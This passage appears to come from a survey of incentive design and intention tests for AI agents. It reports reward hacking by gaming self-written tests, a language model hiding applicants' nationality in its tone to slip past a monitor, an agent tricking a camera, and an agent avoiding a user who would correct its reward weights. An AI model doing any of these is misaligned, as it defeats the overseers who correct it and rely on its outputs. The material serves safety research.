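The designer wants the reward weights to be θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the weights. The agent can also step on tiles that switch each weight between −1 and 1. An ordinary optimal agent sets both weights to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The graph has a path from the agent's early actions through the weights to its later rewards.

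One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current weights. Changing the weights then does not directly raise the reward the agent is planning for. However, its later actions will depend on the later weights, so its present action can still affect the reward through the weights and those later actions. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user to protect its mistaken weights, and gathers rocks.

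The path disappears if the agent plans as though it would keep acting on its current weights. In the example, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as the designer intended. The result depends on further assumptions, such as that the reward function cannot affect the world. If other agents could inspect the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

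Another remedy is to reward the agent according to the weights the user *would* have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent then has no incentive to steer the user towards convenient weights. It may still have an incentive to learn those weights sooner, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could do this in unacceptable ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

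### Path-specific objectives

The same idea can protect things other than the reward. The usual example is a recommender system that maximises clicks, which may gain by changing users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. The system can still affect opinions, but changing them no longer affects its reward.

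A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives an example of removing a system's incentive to change a user's opinions. The system suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5 and the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after clicking one panda post they click every further one. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that maximizes expected clicks shows pandas. If it instead calculates expected clicks as though the user's opinion of pandas never changed, the figure for five panda posts falls to about 0.66, and it shows cats.

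Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The method works as follows:

1. Decide which variables are delicate.
2. Choose a default action, and a policy for later steps.
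3. Estimate how the delicate variables would develop if the agent took the default action.
4. Calculate the utility of each action the agent could take, giving the delicate variables the values from step 3 and letting everything else respond to the action.
5. Train the agent to maximise this utility.

The training objective then has no path from the decision through the delicate variables to the utility, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on them. A designer who cannot simulate the default policy can instead use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or hold them at their current values.

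In the paper's test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there, so it expects no points from the short way and takes the long one. It still takes the short way if the person falls into the river by accident.

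Comparing the four robots shows what the method does and does not prevent. The vase is the delicate variable and the default action is to stay put, so the calculation treats the vase as intact. For this comparison, D loses 5 points for a broken vase instead of 1. Each cell gives the returns from the short route, the long route and staying.

| Robot | Ordinary reward | Path-specific objective | Effect |
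|---|---|---|---|
| A (goal worth 10) | 6 / 4 / 0 | 6 / 4 / 0 | still breaks the vase |
| B (broken vase worth 10) | 6 / −6 / 0 | −4 / −6 / 0 | stays put |
| C (each worth 5) | 6 / −1 / 0 | 1 / −1 / 0 | still breaks the vase |
| D (goal worth 10, broken vase −5) | 1 / 4 / 0 | 6 / 4 / 0 | starts breaking the vase |

The new objective removes B's only reason to move and one of C's two reasons. C's goal is enough to keep it on the short route, so it still breaks the vase, but the breakage is now incidental rather than intended. A never had a reason to break the vase and behaves as before. D is a problem because the new objective also removes the reason its reward gave it to protect the vase.

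Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. A vase on the agent's shortest route is not stable, because the agent could easily break it without aiming to. They think stability is hard to prove in general, though a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. It did not stop the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

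Step 3 is also difficult to estimate. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the required effect, because some variable would have to respond to one action along one path and to a different action along another. The designer therefore needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

Armstrong and Gorman describe how an attempt to remove an incentive can fail when the system relies on a learned estimate. In their example, a mobile game is designed to sell an expensive, flashy mace that is no better than a cheap sword. If the game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries the mace, the player comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. The designer tries to remove the incentive to change the player's rating of the weapons by holding that rating at its original value. But the player's rating and skill always change together in the data, so the system may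 have learned to predict purchases from skill with a mace instead. If so, holding the rating fixed makes no difference, and the game keeps promoting the mace.

Replying to the post, the researchers who proposed the incentive concept agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still influence that variable as a side effect. They said they had added "instrumental" to the name for that reason.

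### Penalising change whatever the reason

Impact penalties take the opposite approach and discourage an agent from changing its surroundings, whether or not the change serves a purpose. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the agent's situation with a baseline and penalises the agent for every state that has become harder to reach. Once a vase is broken, no state with the vase intact is reachable, so the agent is penalised for breaking it. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation instead penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The future tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues (2020) gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable.

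Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is 3 points. The short route is then worth 3 to each of robots A, B and C. A switches to the long route, which is worth 4. B and C still break the vase, because their next-best option, staying put, is worth 0. The penalty therefore stops A, which broke the vase incidentally, but not B and C, which broke it intentionally. The path-specific objective stops only B. With both measures in place, A takes the long route and B and C stay put.

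Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence a variable either as a means to utility or as a side effect. A path-specific objective leaves robot A with an impact incentive on the vase but not an instrumental one.

A penalty also adds a path from the decision through the vase to the reward, which can give the agent new reasons for acting, depending on the baseline. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt in order to break it. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may interfere with changes it did not cause, such as a person eating their food.

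A "stepwise" baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports that, with this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoid these two problems and a third, in which an agent that has already done some irreversible damage has no reason to limit further damage. The paper does not rule out other bad incentives.

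A penalty on change is a poor fit for political beliefs, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Farquhar and colleagues designed their objective for this kind of variable.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

A more recent method removes the incentive to set things up for later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that the designer would reject, and at least two of the steps are needed for it to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it:

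- Ordinary training maximises the reward now plus the expected future rewards.
- MONA maximises the reward now plus an approval score for the present action.

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In the graph, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval. It can still gain by making the overseer overrate its current action.

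The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same correct answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

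In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both versions of the model almost never triggered it, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. Yet the ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

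To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's score, which had been about as high as cash flow alone allowed, hardly changed.

In one run of the same experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning the nationality earned the model a reward instead of a penalty. The model still hid the information in its tone. The penalty was therefore probably not why it hid the information, and the researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

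In a third experiment, set on a simple grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

The hidden signalling in the loan task came back when the researchers lifted the ban on using real outcomes and replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The model had no reason to cooperate with its later self, but it could still gain by passing the nationality to the frozen copy.

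MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a game that the program AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder at the time, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA also removes only the incentive that training supplies, so a model that had learned to pursue multi-step schemes in some other way might continue to do so. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because the risks from those systems were still limited.

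## Inferring intention from how an agent changes its behaviour

A designer knows what reward an agent was trained on, but not what the agent learned from it. The trained policy is usually a neural network with no part labelled as a utility function or a causal model, so an analyst cannot calculate subjective intention directly. For such agents, Ward and colleagues offer a second definition, behavioural intention, which is tested by experiment. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy.

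### Policy oracles and the behavioural definition

Ward and colleagues describe the agent with a *policy oracle*, a function Γ that gives the policy the agent would follow under each intervention on its environment. If M is a model of the unmodified environment, Γ(M) is the agent's policy there. For robot B, which values only a broken vase and short journeys, Γ(M) is "take the short route". If the vase is going to break anyway, Γ gives "stay put". M describes the environment as it really is, because that is what an experimenter can change. It doesn't need to include utilities.

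The definition is the same as that of subjective intention, except that a change of policy replaces the comparison of expected utilities. If π = Γ(M), the agent behaviourally intends an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs, in that setting, to a smallest set of guarantees for which

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with each V in Y as under π in the settings w(V))

Here Y contains the guaranteed variables, and w(V) contains the settings in which the experimenter guarantees V. The behavioural version has no reference set, because the alternative is whatever the agent switches to.

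This raises again the problem of Daniel, the philanthropist who seemed to intend to support schools but not clinics, although he cared equally about both. An experimenter can't tell Daniel which alternatives to consider, but can withdraw the other programme. His only alternative is then to do nothing, so supporting schools and supporting clinics both count as intended.

### Why a change of policy can reveal a reason

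Guaranteeing what a policy already produces does not change how well that policy does. Robot B earns 6 points on the short route whether or not a machine stands ready to break the vase, because B breaks it anyway. In general,

EU(π, with each V in Y as under π in w(V)) = EU(π)

The guarantee can change the utility of the alternatives, but not of π. An agent is robustly optimal if it chooses a utility-maximising policy under every intervention. If such an agent switches to an alternative π̂, π̂ must have become at least as good as π, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if some alternative has become strictly better than π, a robustly optimal agent must switch.

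That leaves ties. When an alternative becomes exactly as good as π, the subjective definition is satisfied, but an optimal agent may follow either policy. Ward and colleagues therefore prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

- **Robust optimality:** the agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention.
- **The tie rule:** the agent follows π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π is strictly better.

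Together, these mean that a set of guarantees changes the policy exactly when it makes some alternative at least as good, so the same sets are minimal under both definitions.

The tie rule can't apply to every pair of policies, since an agent with two policies tied for best could then follow neither. In the proof, π̂ is a baseline policy, such as staying put, that the agent leaves only to gain utility.

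### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

If the tie rule fails, the test can miss a real reason. Suppose setting fire to his garage takes Bob no effort. If he is guaranteed the insurance money either way, leaving the garage alone is worth 0.8, the same as burning it. If Bob settles ties by burning things, he sets the fire anyway, and the money appears not to have been his reason. Adding a small penalty for the action solves this. If the effort of setting the fire reduces the value of burning the garage by 0.1, burning it is worth 0.7 and leaving it alone is still worth 0.8, so Bob doesn't set the fire.

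Ties can also make an outcome look like a reason for acting when it wasn't one. Without its bonus, Breaker earns 10 points on either route. Suppose it takes the short route and breaks the vase, but happens to take the long one when a machine guarantees that the vase will break. Its policy has changed, so it behaviourally intended to break the vase, even though it was indifferent to whether the vase broke.

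Failures of robust optimality are harder to fix. If robot B has never learned what the machine does, it may keep taking the short route, and the test will miss its only reason for doing so. Robot A, which cares about the goal and not the vase, may stop because an unfamiliar machine confuses it, and the test will then wrongly classify breaking the vase as intended. The change in behaviour alone does not show whether the agent reconsidered or malfunctioned.

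Ward and colleagues find support in Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents contain causal models of their world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. An optimal agent switches treatments at the point where their expected utilities are equal, so an observer who knows the agent's utility function can solve that equation for the agent's implicit estimates of what the treatments do. The theorem makes it more plausible that a robust agent understands its environment, but it doesn't show what the agent's utility function is.

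### The CoinRun experiments

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to the agents that learned CoinRun and to the language model GPT-4. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of each level and dies if it touches an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

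Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. In these levels, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

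*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as behaviour in a new situation that fits some goal other than the intended one, even though the agent is still capable of the intended task. The agent counts as capable if a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. The definition does not require the agent to represent any goal internally.

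An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. On one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

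A better comparison is with a coin that the agent cannot see. Shah and colleagues trained their own agents with the coin at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not it was visible, so they probably collected it by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents ran past the coin to the end less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they may have responded to the coin a little. The results need not agree exactly, because the two groups used different learning algorithms, and Shah and colleagues trained a network with memory on almost 100 million levels.

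When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of training levels, their agents ran past moved coins much less often. A reader commenting on the first report of these experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), put the reduction at about two-thirds. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose.

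Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. These results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

Other tasks needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around that corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

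*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents in grid worlds could learn the wrong goal when training drew levels at random. An agent that ignores the coin loses little on average if the coin is rarely moved, so ordinary training may not correct it. Minimax regret training aims to minimise an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score, so it emphasises levels where ignoring the coin lowers the score most. In the paper's experiments, such methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises this shortfall.

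### Running right or reaching the wall

The agents that ignored the coin could have been aiming for the end wall or for somewhere further right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference to them. In the experiment with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent didn't stay there.

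This matters for the equivalence theorem because the policy was not robustly optimal for the values the critic had learned. The critic is the closest thing in the network to a readable utility function, but an analyst who used it as one would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Did the experiments guarantee the coin?

When the coin was placed "directly in front of the agent", the agent trained on fixed coins did not change its policy, so Ward and colleagues infer that it had not intended to get the coin. The agent trained on varied coins stopped travelling to the end of the level once it had the coin, so they infer that it had intended to get it. They acknowledge that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible, and that without this check, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

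Langosco and colleagues, however, put the coin in random accessible places rather than directly in front of the agent. This matters because taking the coin ends the level. Either agent would probably run into a coin directly in its path and stop, whatever it was aiming for.

More seriously, moving the coin is different from guaranteeing it, which would mean the agent got the coin whatever it did. Running to the end as before may now miss the coin, so the value of the original policy can change too, and the argument behind the theorem no longer applies. Moving the coin instead tests whether the agent follows it, which is a different question, though the answer is useful evidence about the agent's aims.

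The two tests can give different results. Suppose an agent gains 4 points from the coin and 8 from reaching the end, and loses 2 by running the whole level. On an ordinary level, running is worth 4 + 8 − 2 = 10. Staying put is worth 4 if the coin is guaranteed and 8 if reaching the end is guaranteed, so the agent still runs in either case. If both are guaranteed, staying put is worth 12, so the agent stays. It therefore intended both outcomes.

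If the coin is in the middle of the level instead, taking it ends the level and is worth 4 − 1 = 3, while running past it to the end is worth 8 − 2 = 6. The agent runs past the coin, even though on ordinary levels the coin was one of its reasons for running.

A real guarantee would have to credit the agent with the coin without ending the level, and the agent would have to be able to detect this. A CoinRun agent's only input is the pixels on the screen, and it has never encountered a guaranteed coin. It may not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. jbkjr and Langosco examined a network in which one internal feature clearly responded to coins at the end of the level. On levels where the coin had been moved, several features responded to a mixture of coins and other objects, such as buzzsaws, and the researchers could not tell how the network was detecting coins. A commenter pointed out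 that this network had been trained on an older version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the researchers had realised.

Checking every set of outcomes is infeasible in CoinRun if each level counts as a setting. An experimenter could guarantee a given outcome in any subset of the 100,000 training levels, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible experiments for that outcome alone.

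Another of Shah and colleagues' environments, Monster Gridworld, comes closer to a guarantee. The agent gains a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Once the monsters are gone, the agent is safe whatever it does. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps then picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they had been collecting them for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, still collected shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, so protection alone does not explain its behaviour.

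Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests gave a similar result. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, it faced levels with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have left the spare ones.

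### A cleaner experiment with the vase robots

The vase room allows a better test, because the experimenter can guarantee each outcome without changing the routes. Suppose a robot with unknown aims takes the short route, reaches the goal and breaks the vase. The experimenter installs two machines. At the end of each run, an arm breaks the vase if it is still whole, and a conveyor carries the robot to the goal if it isn't already there. A lamp on each machine shows whether it is switched on. The experiment then has four steps:

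1. Teach the robot what the lamps mean in other rooms, with other objects and destinations, so that it doesn't rehearse its answer.
2. In the vase room, switch on neither machine, one of them or both, choosing at random for each run.
3. In some further runs, light a lamp and let the arm swing without touching the vase.
4. Compare how often the robot takes each route in each condition.

The machines act only after the robot has finished, so the room looks the same apart from the lamps, and each route carries the same penalty as before. Rewards are not discounted here, so waiting for the machines does not reduce the robot's total reward. Of the four robots described earlier, only B should stay put when just the arm is on, and only A and D should when just the conveyor is on.

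As a check, all four robots, including C, should stay put when both machines are on. A robot that still sets out either has failed to understand the lamps or has a reason that is not on the list, such as valuing the journey itself. The runs in which the arm misses the vase test for the opposite mistake, because a robot that changes its route in those runs is reacting to the machinery itself.

A and D behave identically in this experiment because neither intended the breakage. To test whether the robot has a preference against breaking the vase, the experimenter can shorten the detour so that it subtracts 4.5 points instead of 6. A still prefers the short route, by 6 points to 5.5, but D now prefers the detour, by 5.5 to 5.

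Trained policies often involve some randomness, and any change in the policy counts under the definition, however small, so an experimenter has to decide how large a change matters. If the robot takes the short route in 95 of 100 ordinary runs and 93 of 100 runs with the arm on, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop to 80 would be hard to explain that way.

The experiment covers only two outcomes in one room, and teaching the robot about the lamps could change what it aims for. But it tests the guarantee directly, unlike moving a coin.

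### Preventing an effect instead of guaranteeing it

Anscombe described two ways to contradict someone's intention. One is to tell them that the outcome won't happen even if they act, and the other is to tell them that "it will happen whether you do P or not". The guarantee test uses the second. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) builds a method mainly on the first. It starts from what Compagno calls the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes, which is that an action's effects occur together, so seeing them all does not show which one the agent wanted.

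In Compagno's example, people play sport, which makes them lose weight. Losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. To test whether they play in order to be fit, a researcher "interferes" with one effect at a time and sees whether they keep playing:

- **Medals** lie on a separate branch. The researcher bans the players from competitions. If they play as much as before, medals were not the reason.
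- **A longer life** comes after fitness. The researcher makes the players smoke, which shortens their lives. If they carry on, longevity was not the reason.
- **Weight loss** comes before fitness, so preventing it would prevent fitness too. The researcher instead prevents fitness, by means of a diet without protein. If people keep playing, neither fitness nor anything that follows from it was the reason, and weight loss may have been.

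The method depends on each interference affecting only its target. Smoking also makes it harder to run, and a diet without protein may leave people too tired for sport, so giving up under either condition does not necessarily reveal a player's purpose.

Preventing an outcome and guaranteeing it have the same effect on an agent's choice between acting and doing nothing, provided the values of the outcomes are additive. Suppose acting is worth T after costs, doing nothing is worth 0, and one of the outcomes is worth v. If a researcher prevents that outcome, the agent compares T − v with 0. If a researcher guarantees it, the agent compares T with v. Either way, the agent has reason to act only if T is greater than v. Preventing one outcome at a time therefore also misses both of robot C's reasons.

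The methods give different results when one outcome can substitute for another. Someone who is locked out shouts to two neighbours, each of whom has a spare key. If one neighbour can't come, the other still might, so the person shouts anyway. Preventing each visit in turn therefore makes both look unintended. If either neighbour is certain to come, the person doesn't need to shout, so the guarantee test identifies both visits as intended.

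When outcomes are useful only together, testing for intention by preventing an outcome is quicker than testing by guaranteeing it. The coffee robot will give up if there are no beans, but if its only alternative is to do nothing, the guarantee test has to cover every step at once.

Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, also uses situations that resemble guarantees. To find out whether people light fires for heat or for light, a researcher can check whether they light them when the room is already warm, and then compare bright and dark rooms at similar temperatures. This method needs no utility function. Compagno considers that an advantage over definitions that assume agents maximise expected utility, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, because people's real reasons may not be the rational ones.

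Such comparisons can use records of ordinary behaviour as well as experiments, provided the researcher adjusts for other causes. If a cleaning company's logs showed that a robot takes the short route just as often when someone has already broken the vase, that would be evidence that the robot does not take that route to break it. But if vases mostly get broken at night, when the long route is locked, the robot may be taking the short route then because it is the only one open.

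Neither method shows that the system being tested is an agent. A thermostat switches the heating off when the room would be warm anyway, so on the behavioural definition it intends the room to be warm. Compagno leaves the researcher to decide what counts as an action. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as maximising a utility.

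## Whether the reason lies in the trained policy or in its training

An experimenter can guarantee an outcome for a reinforcement learning agent in two ways. One is to freeze the trained network, so that it stops learning, and then change its environment. The other is to retrain the agent in the changed environment and compare the new policy with the old one. The two tests can give opposite results.

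Robot B gains 10 points from a broken vase and loses 4 by taking the short route. Suppose the vase was whole at the start of every training run, and the network learned to take the short route from the door. The experimenter then switches on the arm that breaks the vase at the end of each run. The frozen network still takes the short route, so by the frozen test it did not intend to break the vase. If the robot trains with the arm on, staying put earns 10 points and the short route earns 6, so it learns to stay put. Broken vases therefore explain why training produced the original policy, even though the finished policy does not depend on them.

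| Robot | Frozen network, arm on | After retraining with the arm on |
|---|---|---|
| A, which values only the goal | short route | short route |
| A, if unfamiliar machinery confuses it | stops | short route |
| B, with a fixed habit | short route | stays put |
| B, if it can work out what the arm does | stays put | stays put |

The retraining test solves one problem with the frozen test. When robot A stops out of confusion, the frozen test wrongly classifies A's breaking of the vase as intended. With more training, A gets used to the arm and takes the short route again.

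However, the retraining test may reveal more about the reward than about the policy. In CoinRun, the coin was the only source of reward, so it explains even the training of the agent that ran past the coin. An engineer needs the frozen test to predict what a finished network will do and the retraining test to learn which part of the reward to change.

The result of retraining can also depend on whether it starts from a new network or the old one. If B lost no points for moving, the short route and staying put would both earn 10 points with the arm on. Training would then favor neither, so a new network might not learn the short route, while the old network might keep taking it.

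Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition is compatible with both tests, because it leaves open how the agent arrives at its policy under each intervention.

### Adding the origins of a policy to the causal graph

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents the difference with extra variables. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the opposite way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

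Each ordinary variable in the graph has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for its utility is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for its decision is its policy. An arrow from the utility mechanism to the policy means the mouse would have a different policy if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

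Moving the cheese in a single run, after the mouse has finished learning, intervenes on an ordinary variable, while moving it in every run, so that the mouse can adapt, intervenes on a mechanism. For most reinforcement learning agents, the first corresponds to the frozen test and the second to the retraining test. People can often adapt without retraining, because someone can tell them what has changed.

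Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent by itself either, because if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, they count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

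Their method also separates ends from means, whereas the guarantee test counts both as intended. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, an experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, such experiments recover the correct graph, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Two of these assumptions are that agents choose optimally under every intervention on a mechanism and that they break ties in a fixed order.

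Adaptation shows that a variable matters to an agent, but not which value of that variable the agent is trying to bring about. If the long route lowers robot D's score by only 4.5 points, D takes it to spare the vase, but D would switch to the short route if the vase became unbreakable. D's policy adapts to the vase even though D never tries to break it. To test whether an agent intends a particular outcome, the experimenter still has to guarantee that outcome.

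Adding mechanism variables also reveals a gap in the graphical analysis of incentives. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such models to data from past users. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would differ, and so would the model and eventually the policy. The ordinary graph doesn't show this path. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism except a policy depends on other mechanisms.

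The result can also depend on which parts of the system the analyst treats as the agent. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict reward, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's objective is accurate prediction, so an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will find no incentive to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together steer the world towards reward.

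### Lever presses and unpleasant food

Psychologists face the same question about animals. A hungry rat learns to press a lever because pressing brings food, but it may later press out of habit rather than for the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this by giving rats an aversion to the food after training, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

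Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats were tested with a lever that no longer produced food, the first group pressed less than the controls in both experiments. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference was not just a general effect of becoming averse to a food.

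Withholding the food makes this close to a frozen test, because the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant. To press less, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, injections of lithium chloride gave rats an aversion to sucrose pellets. The rats still pressed a lever as much as control rats while it produced no pellets, but they pressed less than the controls once it produced pellets again. The test without pellets, taken alone, would have suggested that the pellets had no influence on the pressing.

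Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, while a guarantee removes the need to act for it. A procedure called contingency degradation is closer to a guarantee. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then receives the food whether or not it presses. The animal becomes less likely to press. But it discovers the change by receiving free food while it is still learning, so the experiment corresponds to the retraining test.

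In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend the criteria for intentional action that they proposed in 1990. Under these criteria, an intentional explanation of an animal's action is justified only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it will cause and a desire for that result. Experimenters test for the belief by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and for the desire by changing the outcome's value.

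An animal can meet one criterion without the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 responded to a change in the outcome's value but seemed insensitive to a change in whether their actions produced it. The drug may have disrupted their memory of the link between their actions and the outcome. Their remaining behavior may have come from a learned attraction to signals of food, which also weakens when the food loses its value.

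Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry and expects this to change how hard they work for sugar solution. It does so only if the rats have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty, so a researcher who skipped this step would wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting for the solution. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar error in research on people, where ineffective devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

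A change in behaviour has to make sense as a way of getting the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because it had always signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. Its pecking died away, the food returned, and the pecking started again. This happened twice in 40 trials. Food controlled the pecking throughout, but the bird started pecking again because of the food it got by not pecking.

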